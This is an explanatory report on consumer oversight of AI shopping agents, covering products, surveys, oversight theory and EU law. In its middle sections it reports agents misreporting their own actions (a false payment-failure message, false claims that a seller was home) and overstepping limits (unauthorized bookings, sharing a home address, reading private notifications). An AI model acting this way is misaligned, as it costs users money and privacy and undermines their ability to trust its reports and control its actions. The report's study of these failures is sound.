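# Can consumers meaningfully oversee AI agents that buy things for them?

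## What does an AI agent do when it shops for someone?

A purchasing agent is software, built on an AI model, that can search for products, choose among them, fill a cart and pay on a person's behalf. Earlier chatbots could recommend a kettle but left the shopper to buy it. *AI shopping agents*, a guide to the UK rules from the law firm CMS, notes that the word "agent" has no settled definition and sorts shopping agents into those that assist and those that also carry out the transaction. *Talk to my AI agent*, a report from the consulting firm Accenture (Wright, Oteh and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction between an assistant, which responds when prompted while the consumer drives every step, and an agent, which acts for the consumer within permissions the consumer has set.

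Between September and November 2026, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an agent that can make purchases. The companies say that users remain in charge. Meta writes in *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch page for its agent, "Each person stays in control of their Muse." How much control a person has depends on what they can see and when they can see it.

Suppose a shopper asks for wide running shoes for at most $120. The agent finds a wide pair for $108, but they are final sale, so they can't be returned, and the seller has no ratings. The shopper didn't rule out either of these things, but a friend running the same errand would probably have called to check before buying the shoes.

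The agent finds those shoes by repeating a loop. At its centre is a language model, a program that takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. Ordinary software around the model gives it tools, such as a web search, a browser and a means of paying. The model receives the shopper's request and instructions from the company that runs the agent, then outputs a call to one of the tools, such as a search for wide running shoes under $120. The software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model might then call a tool to open a page or select a size. The loop ends when the model makes a recommendation or calls the payment tool.

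Product information reaches the model in two ways: the agent reads shops' websites, or sellers send in data. An agent with a browser reads pages and fills in forms much as a person would. Muse does this with its own browser on a virtual machine (a private computer in Meta's cloud). For the second route, OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how merchants supply product feeds and promotions through a shared format called the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Target, Sephora and Best Buy already do this, and Shopify passes on its merchants' catalogues without any work on their part. A feed is tidier than a web page, but its contents come from the seller. If the record for the $108 shoes includes a price and a width but nothing about returns, the model can't take returns into account unless the agent looks for that information itself.

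A shopper who asks an agent for shoes sees the request and the purchase, but not how the agent made its choice. A system like this is called a black box. Companies can reveal part of the process. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that the user can watch Muse's browser at work, and Meta promises a complete audit trail of what the agent has done and plans to do. But an audit trail can show that the agent opened eleven pages and chose the fourth pair without showing why it chose that pair. Often the company that made the agent cannot explain the choice either. No programmer wrote a rule for weighing a seller's missing ratings against a lower price. The agent weighs them through arithmetic on billions of numbers that were adjusted during training, and engineers who can read all of those numbers may still be unable to identify which ones determined the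 choice.

### From recommending to buying

Shoppers can delegate some or all of a purchase to an AI agent. The steps form a commitment ladder: the agent recommends an item, draws up a shortlist, adds something to the cart, goes through checkout and finally buys. A mistake up to the cart stage wastes a little of the shopper's time, but a mistaken purchase can cost them $108. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Visa executive Forestell thought most people were already comfortable using AI to discover products, but said that going from recommending to purchasing "just requires a whole different level of trust."

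Agents make purchases at the highest levels of autonomy, but they already do much of the choosing at the lower levels. By the time an agent presents a shortlist of three pairs of shoes, it has passed over all the others, and the shopper will probably never hear of them. Wright and colleagues describe the same effect on sellers. When an agent creates the shortlist, the choice happens earlier, and brands can drop out before any person has considered them. A shopper who presses the buy button herself still makes the final decision, but only among the products the agent shortlisted.

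A consumer can exert control over the agent at three points. Before the run, she can set rules such as a maximum price or a ban on unrated sellers. At the purchase, she can answer an approval prompt, a message that stops the agent until she allows or refuses the action. Afterwards, she can check records, return items and dispute purchases. A plan that Visa and OpenAI announced in June 2026 covers all three. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, and Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (payments reversed through the card system).

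The shoes could easily get past all of these safeguards. A $120 cap allows them, and a rule would stop them only if the shopper had thought of final sales in advance. An approval prompt showing the item and the total would look fine unless it also mentioned the returns policy and the missing ratings. CMS expects that consumers who receive something they would not have ordered will in most cases be able to return it for a refund, but that may well not apply to a final sale.

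### What is on the market in late 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, free for most uses. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Muse can go through a shop's checkout but shows the user the total for approval before it pays. A separate agent called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet, and either allows an action, blocks it or refers it to the user. Users can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios they were mindful that people who are asked about every small action may start approving by reflex. Muse therefore requires approval for more sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorised. Payment runs through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card to hide the real card details.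 On eligible purchases, Link covers damaged or lost items and provides a return guarantee.

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, first for US sellers on Etsy, with more than a million Shopify merchants to follow (Fortune, 2025). Buyers confirmed their shipping details and paid the merchant without leaving the app, and the merchant handled delivery and returns (Modern Retail, *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*, 2026). On 3 March 2026 Shopify's president told an investor conference that only around a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind (Retail Systems, *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*). Three weeks later OpenAI announced that the first version had lacked the flexibility it wanted, that merchants could use their own checkouts, and that it would focus on product discovery.

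OpenAI's retreat is weak evidence about what consumers would do if agents could buy nearly anywhere. So few Shopify stores supported the checkout that shoppers had little chance to accept or reject it, and OpenAI's own explanation concerned what merchants needed. Shoppers' lack of interest may still have played a part. In *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*, Forrester reports on an online panel of adults in the US, UK and Canada who regularly use answer engines, its term for chatbots of this kind. Completing a purchase was the use they had taken up least.

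OpenAI's second attempt comes closer to testing that. ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, lets an agent pay in a form that businesses can accept with their existing systems, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). For now, it is open only to US Pro subscribers, through agents that OpenAI calls dots. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card for every purchase, then approves it with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, and each approval leaves a record. The card network issues a token, a stand-in card number, for the payment only after the user approves.

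The scan is good evidence that the cardholder approved the purchase, but no evidence that she noticed the words "final sale". Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, category or period. The approval screen would then disappear, leaving those limits as the user's only control before the sale.

Under the "Agent Profiles" Walmart announced in October 2026, customers will be able to require approval for every purchase or let an agent buy on its own up to a spending limit, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). With only a spending limit, an agent could buy the $108 shoes before the shopper had heard of them. Walmart will also keep agents' purchases separate from a customer's personal orders, which should make an unwanted purchase easier to find later.

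Anthropic's Claude can work for either the buyer or the retailer. Anthropic unveiled an agent called Claude Duet in the same week as Walmart's announcement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New AI Agent Purchases Business Supplies* (2026) describes the app as a "proactive agent" for professionals and small business owners, with purchasing among its jobs, so its first customers are not quite ordinary shoppers. For retailers, Anthropic's *Building Commerce Agents with Claude* offers a blueprint for building their own shopping agents within days. The retailer and its partners still handle checkout, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Built the Shopping Brain and Skipped the Wallet* (2026).

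Amazon blocks outside agents from its store, and its own shopping agent has the largest audience. By Amazon's count, Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Selected US customers could begin using it by text message in November 2026 (James, 2026, *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature*). *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (MobileSyrup, 2026) describes tools that compare products, track prices, fill the cart and buy essentials. Another tool, Buy for Me, lets US customers buy from other retailers' websites without leaving Amazon. The user count does not separate people who only asked Alexa about a product from those who let it spend money.

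### How much people say they would hand over

In Accenture's survey, the largest on the question, Wright and colleagues surveyed 25,590 consumers online in 16 countries between 7 and 22 January 2026. 74% said they would have an agent carry out specific tasks, 32% would let it make a purchase decision that they checked before payment, and 9% would let it choose and buy by itself within set boundaries. Accenture advises retailers and brands on selling through agents, so it has an interest in delegation appearing widespread and imminent.

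The tasks in the 74% group include reordering goods and renewing subscriptions, which both spend money, so the gap between 74% and 9% is not the gap between browsing and buying. Most respondents kept the choice of what to buy for themselves. On this scale, the request for running shoes belongs with the 32% if the shopper sees the pair before paying, and with the 9% if she does not.

The report gives more prominence to a second 74%, the share who would trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend if someone else had to do their buying. This seems at odds with the 9%, but people can trust an agent more than a friend without trusting either much, so the comparison is a poor guide to what they would authorise. The type of purchase matters too, though less than one might expect. Openness to fully autonomous buying reached 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and utilities, and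 no other type passed 8.6%.

Gartner (2026), a research firm that sells advice to marketers among others, found a similar result with different questions and a far smaller sample. In its survey of 322 US consumers, also in January 2026, willingness to let AI make purchase decisions was highest, at 11%, for cheap things like household supplies. With so few respondents, that figure could be off by about three points in either direction, even if the sample was perfectly random.

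A survey by the trade publication Vogue Business, reported by Sataua, found that a higher share, 31%, would outsource shopping to an agent that understood their taste and purchase history. The question does not separate buying with approval from buying without it, and Accenture's 32% for buying with approval is probably the better comparison. In the same Vogue Business survey, 72% said they would not share their card details. Muse and ChatGPT Wallet address that worry by hiding the real card number from the agent. This protects shoppers from theft, but it doesn't prevent the agent from making a poor purchase. Shoppers could therefore come to feel much safer using an agent without gaining any more control over what it buys.

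Accenture and Gartner ran their surveys months before Muse existed, so most of the answers were guesses about a product that people had not tried. Those answers may change, since 31% of Accenture's respondents said that experimenting with cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with autonomous buying. Data on how people have behaved since then is only starting to appear. *Agentic AI* (Mousicos, 2026) cites data from the security company HUMAN in which Muse accounted for an average of 72% of daily requests from AI agents, and 84% of the requests went to product and search pages. A purchase takes many page requests but only one payment, so that share is a poor guide to how often people let Muse buy.

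## What has gone wrong when people let agents buy and book?

The best-documented mishaps with purchasing agents so far involve Muse. In some, the agent falsely reported what had happened. In others, it relied on a permission broader than the user had understood, or did something nobody had asked for. The last two are overreach, which means acting beyond what the user asked for or would have allowed. False reporting is a separate problem, since an agent can buy the right thing and still misreport the payment.

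### A hotel room booked twice

Within days of the September launch of Meta's Muse agent, a journalist used it to book two nights at a Marriott hotel in Santa Monica, California. After the journalist provided card details, Muse displayed an error message saying that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. When the journalist showed it a screenshot of the charge, Muse provided a Marriott confirmation number, but it had booked the same stay twice. Hotel staff had to cancel one of the rooms to spare the journalist a further $408 plus taxes and fees. The story appeared in The Information as *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*, and Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026) summarises it in French.

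The journalist caught the first error by checking the charge itself, which Muse did not control. Someone who trusted the error message would probably have tried again and paid twice. Le Fil IA does not say whether Muse repeated the booking on its own or the journalist approved a second attempt after the first seemed to fail. AI agents wrote the summary and the site published it without a human reading it first, so its details deserve some caution.

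A rival assistant called Instinct drew similar complaints that month. According to Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), it cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query, made reservations without permission and ran up a $200 restaurant no-show fee.

### A buyer outside the building

In late September, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, was selling a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. He asked Muse to handle inquiries and gave it his building's address as the pickup location. He also chose "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). That setting is a standing rule, which is a decision made in advance to allow a kind of action, refuse it or be asked each time.

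Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) retells the Guardian's account of what followed. A buyer named Usman asked whether the keyboard was still available. Muse immediately said yes, agreed a price with him and sent him the address. Several hours later he arrived with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse replied in Robb's name, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and knew nothing about the visit. Usman gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later Muse sent him an apology, again in Robb's name. Usman told the Guardian that he thought he was dealing with Robb the whole time.

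Robb learned of the deal and the meeting from Muse only after they had happened, Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. He first wrote to Usman himself about a day after the visit. Robb said Muse had also accepted lowball offers without checking with him.

David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied publicly that Meta had looked into similar reports before and found each time that Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. After Meta reviewed Robb's case, Singleton said there had been "no breach of privacy controls". Robb went through the activity with Meta and learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing his address. He says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer.

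Meta and Robb could both be right about the permission. Robb thought he had allowed Muse to answer questions about a keyboard, and he expected it to ask again before it accepted an offer or invited anyone over. A human assistant would have seen the difference between "yes, it's still available" and "come to my home tonight", but the permission system treated both as Marketplace replies, which Robb had allowed. The report that Robb was at home, which Usman relied on, was false regardless of the permission settings.

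Robb then told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him. This is an instructed limit, which the user states to the agent and the agent may or may not follow. *Muse Said He Was Home*, a commentary on the case by Chatbots Behaving Badly, reports that Robb also told Muse to stop sharing his address, but that Muse shared it again when he tested the instruction with friends. If so, Robb knew what he wanted to prevent and told the agent plainly, but it still happened.

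### What Meta's own staff reported

In November, a Reuters investigation, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), reviewed more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees about things Muse had done that they did not want. These employees should understand Muse better than most people. Waldvogel (2026), in a social media post, quotes Reuters as saying that one employee reported Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. PYMNTS put the same case in its headline, *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026). Few details are known, but this is the plainest example so far of an agent committing a user's money without being asked, on terms that make the money hard to recover.

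Muse reminded another employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She had not given Muse access to other apps and did not recall being asked for it. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had default permission to read push notifications, the alerts that apps put on the screen. Reuters, working with staff at Signal and the non-profit AI Now Institute, reproduced the access. On an Android phone, Muse read messages through the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the settings that help people with disabilities operate a computer. Both times it bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps and relied on permissions from the initial setup.

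Meta's spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. As in Robb's case, the company cites a permission, but the user remembers agreeing to something narrower. The employee found out that Muse had read her notifications only because it sent her the reminder.

Other employees received messages about product orders they had not placed and bank balances that were not theirs. One man, who used Muse to check the weather for fishing and had never discussed banking with it, got balances for a Capital One and a Charles Schwab account. Roberts called Reuters' examples "isolated incidents" and attributed many of the apparent mix-ups to hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. He said Meta had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to someone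 else.

A shopper who gets a message about an order she never placed has the same difficulty. Muse may have bought something, the order may be another customer's, or there may be no order. Asking Muse is a poor way to find out, so she has to check with the shop or her bank, as the journalist in Santa Monica did.

### How common are these failures?

Two dozen complaints show what can go wrong, but they can't give a failure rate without a count of the purchases that went smoothly. People had downloaded Muse more than 10 million times by mid-November, and many of the posts that Paul reviewed came from a group where staff flag problems.

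A much larger collection of complaints has the same limitation but gives a better idea of the range. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) gathered 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for complaints about how an agent had handled a task, such as exceeding the request or falsely reporting success, and excluded cases where the agent simply lacked the ability. They drafted categories from 120 posts, then used a language model to search larger samples for missing ones, and a researcher reviewed its proposals. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups.

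A second program, also built on a language model, applied the taxonomy to the whole collection and flagged 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. Judged against human labels, its flags were right 95% of the time on average across the categories, but it missed about a third of the failures that people found.

In the largest group, 29.0% of the failures, agents ran on without progress, wasted resources or stopped too early. In another 26.8%, they ignored instructions or departed from the expected plan. Misrepresentation (17.3%) and failures to respect the limits of the agent's authority (15.7%) come next, and these two groups are the closest to the Muse incidents. The remaining failures were poor social conduct such as flattery and overconfidence (6.8%), exposure of information (2.5%), and satisfying the literal wording of a goal but not its purpose (1.9%).

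The taxonomy has categories that closely match both false reports and actions nobody asked for. The most common kind of misrepresentation, in which the agent misreports its own actions, made up 10.3% of all failures. Muse did this with the hotel payment. Agents went outside the task in 7.5% of failures, and in 4.2% they took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. Complaints about agents that asked when they should have gone ahead were much rarer, at 1.2%.

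The taxonomy has no category for cases where users grant a broader permission than they realise. It compares what the agent did with what the user expected, so Robb's case would probably count as a failure to ask or an exposure of information. Users who don't know what a setting covers will naturally describe the result as the agent's misbehaviour, and some of the failures listed under the agent's authority may have begun with a badly worded permission prompt.

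These percentages are shares of complaints, mostly from forums about coding tools and AI models, and the researchers did not intend them to show how often each failure happens. To get closer to that, they surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, 45% of them software engineers and 32% researchers. When asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios for five categories, and every category matched at least one participant's experience. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

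How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many participants had experienced it (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). Counting news stories about Muse would probably not be a better guide to which shopping failures are common.

The survey also suggests why the worst failures may be underreported. Participants tended to rate the more serious categories as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). The severe, hard-to-notice failures included taking a consequential step without asking and misreporting an action. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only 14 to 17 people rated each category and some were imagining failures they had never experienced. But people can't report failures they didn't notice, so hidden failures are probably more common than any survey of users will show.

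The same failure could be worse in shopping than in coding. One participant whose agent had overstepped compared the changed files with the originals, discarded the changes and redid the work, and rated the failure only slightly serious. The Meta employee with the Airbnb booking could not simply discard what the agent had done. The longer-term fix participants described most often, at 36% of the total, was to change their instructions to the agent. Robb tried the same thing, and it may also work poorly for shopping.

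### Which incidents would Meta's approval rule have stopped?

Six days after the Reuters investigation, GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) described Meta's stated rule for British users. Each purchase needs separate approval, even if the shopper has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. Permission to read email does not include permission to send it. Users can also take over the agent's browser or stop the task.

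Meta had made much the same promise at the US launch, before any of the incidents. The table assumes the rule works as Meta describes it.

| What Muse did | Type of failure | Would approval of each purchase have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported that a hotel payment had failed | False report | No, the error came after the payment |
| Booked the same hotel stay twice | Apparently an action nobody asked for | Perhaps, if the prompt mentioned the first booking |
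| Sent out Robb's address and arranged a pickup | Permission broader than he understood | No, he was selling, not buying |
| Assured the buyer that Robb was home | False report | No |
| Booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay | Action nobody asked for | Yes, if the employee had read the prompt and refused |
| Read Signal messages | Permission broader than the user understood | No |
| Sent employees messages about orders they had not placed | Probably a false report | No, unless Muse had really placed the orders |

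The rule fits the Airbnb case best, yet the booking apparently went through when Meta was already promising to ask for approval. Perhaps no prompt appeared, or perhaps the employee approved something without realising it was a booking. An approval step can stop a purchase only if the agent has no way to pay without it. GeekRadar notes that the one-time card Link can generate is limited to the approved purchase. An agent that skipped the prompt on that route should therefore have no card to pay with. But according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, an independent inspection of Muse's code found three separate checkout paths. A card the customer has already saved with a shop or booking site might not have the same protection, unless Meta's own software blocks the checkout.

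The double hotel booking exposes a different weakness. If Muse did ask before the second booking, the journalist would have had good reason to say yes, having just read that the first payment had failed. An accurate prompt for the second room would not have helped much if that message was false.

Some commitments don't involve a checkout. When Muse accepted a low offer for Robb's keyboard, it agreed to give up some of his money, but he had no payment to approve. The complaints about Instinct raise the same problem for any agent with a rule like Meta's. Cancelling a flight is not a purchase, though replacing it may be expensive. A restaurant reservation can be free to make, so the rule would allow it, and the $200 charge applies only if nobody turns up.

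## What makes oversight meaningful rather than nominal?

Meta's approval rule requires a person to approve every purchase, yet even an accurate prompt might not have prevented the double hotel booking. Oversight of this kind is nominal because someone takes part, but the result is the same as if nobody had looked. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have proposed several accounts of what would make oversight meaningful. Most of them had weapons, hiring software or government algorithms in mind, so their accounts need some adjusting before they apply to consumer purchases such as running shoes.

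### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She has causal power, meaning she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She has epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about her situation, including which action would avert the harm. She has self-control, meaning she can decide on that action and carry it out. And she has fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk. The first three conditions together make her morally responsible for the outcome. Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

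If the shopper's agent asks her to approve the $108 shoes, she has causal power if refusing stops the payment. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button. A refuse button would be a pseudo-option if the agent could still pay by another route.

She fails to stop the shoe purchase because she lacks epistemic access. She doesn't need perfect knowledge, as Sterz and colleagues stress, and she doesn't need to know how the model weighed price against ratings. But she does need to know that the sale is final, because she would refuse if she knew. A prompt that described the cushioning in detail but left this out would not give her the access she needs.

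Self-control matters here because it includes attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. A shopper answering her fifteenth prompt of the week while cooking dinner is not much better placed to concentrate. A reliable agent may make this worse. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it, is most likely when the machine is usually right, because it is then rational to pay attention to other things.

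A shopper may lack fitting intentions for oversight, even though the agent is spending her own money. She is a customer who wants the purchase finished, but as an overseer she must be willing to delay it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists this double role among the main difficulties of overseeing AI agents.

People may partly sense when their control is only nominal. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. It would be risky to rely on shoppers having the same feeling, because a button to approve or refuse a purchase looks like a real choice whether or not they have the facts.

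### Whose reasons does the agent follow?

A second account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can be "in the loop" without having meaningful control. For example, someone might press a button whenever a light comes on but lack the information or options to influence anything important. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

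Tracking depends on what the system would have done in other circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow, which happened to be in most of the wolf pictures. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. A purchasing agent can also make the right choice for the wrong reasons. Suppose it picks a good pair of shoes that the shopper can return. It has tracked her reasons only if it would have rejected the same pair, or at least asked her, had the sale been final. An agent that takes the first wide pair under $120 might repeatedly pick returnable shoes by luck. To find out whether an agent is tracking her reasons, someone would have to vary the terms of sale and see whether its choice changed, which a shopper buying one pair can hardly do.

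When applied to shopping, the account has a gap because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons are relevant in a given setting. A system must track human reasons, but these can be the reasons of designers or legislators instead of the user's. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. An agent that steered shoppers towards whichever shoes paid the highest commission could be tracking its maker's reasons perfectly. When the agent is spending the shopper's money, the relevant reasons are obviously hers, and the account isn't much use to her unless it includes that requirement.

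Tracing applies well to Robb's keyboard sale, one of the Muse incidents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders overestimate the weapon, so nobody both understands it and feels answerable for it. Robb's sale is similar because Meta could tell what his standing permission covered but left the decision to him, and he misjudged it.

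On this account, a rule set weeks before a purchase can count as control, provided that whoever set it understood what the agent would do with it. Changing the conditions in which the agent operates can also improve control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving automated cars their own lanes if they can't deal safely with pedestrians. Similarly, a company could limit its agent to goods that buyers can return, so that the agent's failure to consider return terms would do less harm.

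### Can a duty to oversee make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of algorithms used in places such as courts and welfare offices. He found that the policies assume people can perform this oversight, though most research suggests they cannot. He argues that requiring it therefore does harm by lending legitimacy to flawed algorithms, creating a false sense of security, and letting vendors and agencies shift the blame to the junior employee who signed off.

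Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. If the same rule applied to purchasing agents, a company could not cite its approval prompt as a safeguard until it had shown that people who see the prompt refuse bad purchases.

The comparison with government is imperfect because a defendant can't opt out of a court's risk score, while a shopper can stop using an agent that has let her down. But the shift of blame may be worse in shopping, because the person who approves the purchase also loses the money. In its reply to Robb, Meta stressed permissions, which moved the argument from what the agent did to what the user agreed to.

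Sterz and colleagues are less pessimistic than Green. They describe the evidence as mixed, cite studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors, and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has settled what it is. This disagreement matters less for shopping than it might seem because, on both views, the value of an approval prompt depends on the conditions in which people answer it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that those conditions are poor for AI agents because the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who have virtually none of the tools they would need and whose skills decline with long use of automation.

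### Does the EU's oversight law cover a shopping agent?

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, makes several of these ideas legal duties. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system.

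Sterz and colleagues find most of their own conditions in this list, though not fitting intentions, and they object that the law never defines effectiveness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) finds that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to the requirement. It is much easier for an inspector to check that a stop button works than to check that people will press it at the right moment.

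The main duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider must build in safeguards or identify measures for the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes people using a system for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer, so a woman buying her own running shoes has no duties here. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Frequently Asked Questions* also states that the Act does not affect private use. A small business owner who uses an agent to order supplies could be a deployer. Meta and OpenAI would be providers, but Article 14 would bind them only if their agents were high-risk.

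An AI agent that does ordinary shopping is almost certainly not high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system can be high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, which doesn't apply here. Otherwise it must have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas such as policing, employment and essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive. It includes judging whether a person is creditworthy, but not personalised marketing. If a shopper wanted to pay for shoes in instalments, an agent that assessed her credit could be high-risk, but one that only helped her fill in the application would not be. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, draw a similar line for customer service agents, which can process refunds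 and change orders without becoming high-risk unless they are part of credit or insurance decisions.

Adding an approval prompt would not change a system's classification, which depends on what the provider intends the system to do. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a use that the marketing promotes. General assistants such as Muse and ChatGPT might therefore come under Article 14 because of uses unrelated to shopping. The guidelines are not binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

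Even then, Article 14 would offer the shopper limited help. It aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and losing $108 on shoes that don't fit hardly threatens any of these. The duties for Annex III systems also start only on 2 December 2027, because an amending law postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Other parts of the Act already apply to agents that are not high-risk. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* page mentions the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, as well as transparency rules, though it describes the Commission's thinking about agents as "only preliminary".

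### When is a review worth the trouble?

Reviewing a purchase takes time, and sometimes that time is worth more than what the shopper gains by catching mistakes. Comparing a shopper who reviews everything her agent proposes with one who approves everything without review shows when this is the case.

Let p be the chance that a proposed purchase is bad, and L the loss if it goes ahead. The reviewer refuses a share d of the bad purchases, which is her detection rate, so on average she saves p·d·L per purchase. She also refuses a share f of the good ones by mistake. Each of those refusals costs her B, perhaps because she has to find the item again or misses a sale. Good purchases make up 1 − p of the total, so her mistaken refusals cost (1 − p)·f·B on average. Every review also costs c in attention, whatever she decides. Altogether:

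gain from review = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

Suppose that 2% of proposed purchases are bad, that each bad one would lose the shopper $100, and that she never refuses a good one. Each review takes her 30 seconds, and she values her time at $20 an hour, so c is $0.17. Review then gains her $1.63 per purchase if she catches 90% of the bad ones, but loses her $0.07 per purchase if she catches only 5%.

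With these numbers, she breaks even by detecting only 8% to 9% of bad purchases. But the inputs are illustrative, and modest changes to them affect the result considerably. If she also refuses 5% of good purchases, and each mistaken refusal costs her $10, she must catch about a third of the bad ones to break even. For an $8 box of dishwasher tablets, with the whole price at risk, even a perfect reviewer loses a cent per purchase, because the expected loss she prevents, 2% of $8, is less than the cost of reviewing.

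The loss L covers only what she can't get back. An easy return reduces it to the trouble of posting a parcel, while a final sale or a non-refundable Airbnb booking can cost her nearly the full price. It is therefore better to prompt her about purchases that are hard to reverse than about every purchase.

Better agents make review harder to justify. If only 0.5% of proposals were bad, the shopper would again have to catch about a third of the bad ones to break even, this time assuming she never refused a good one, and automation bias would make her more likely to stop checking. This can be good news, because she would lose less without review. But a low average loss can include a rare, very large one, so someone who could not absorb a $2,000 mistake might sensibly review large purchases even at a small expected loss.

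The formula also leaves out Green's concern about blame. If approving a purchase weakens the shopper's claim to a refund, review has another drawback, and a careless approval could leave her worse off than no approval.

### Do consumers need to understand what they delegate?

Meaningful oversight may seem to demand too much of shoppers, who already delegate choices they don't understand. A traveller lets a travel agent pick the flights, a parent trusts a brand of baby food without knowing how the company chooses its suppliers, and a vegetable-box subscriber cooks whatever arrives. They care whether the results are good. On this view, consumers need results they can trust from a purchasing agent more than they need to understand how it works, and they would lose much of the benefit if they had to supervise it.

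Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of pilots gives this view some support. A pilot can't verify every system on an aircraft, so has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them fails in their duty, responsibility for an accident may trace back to that person instead of the pilot. Someone still has to understand the system, though, and designers have a duty not to make it unduly difficult for users to check whether the system lets them do what they ought to do.

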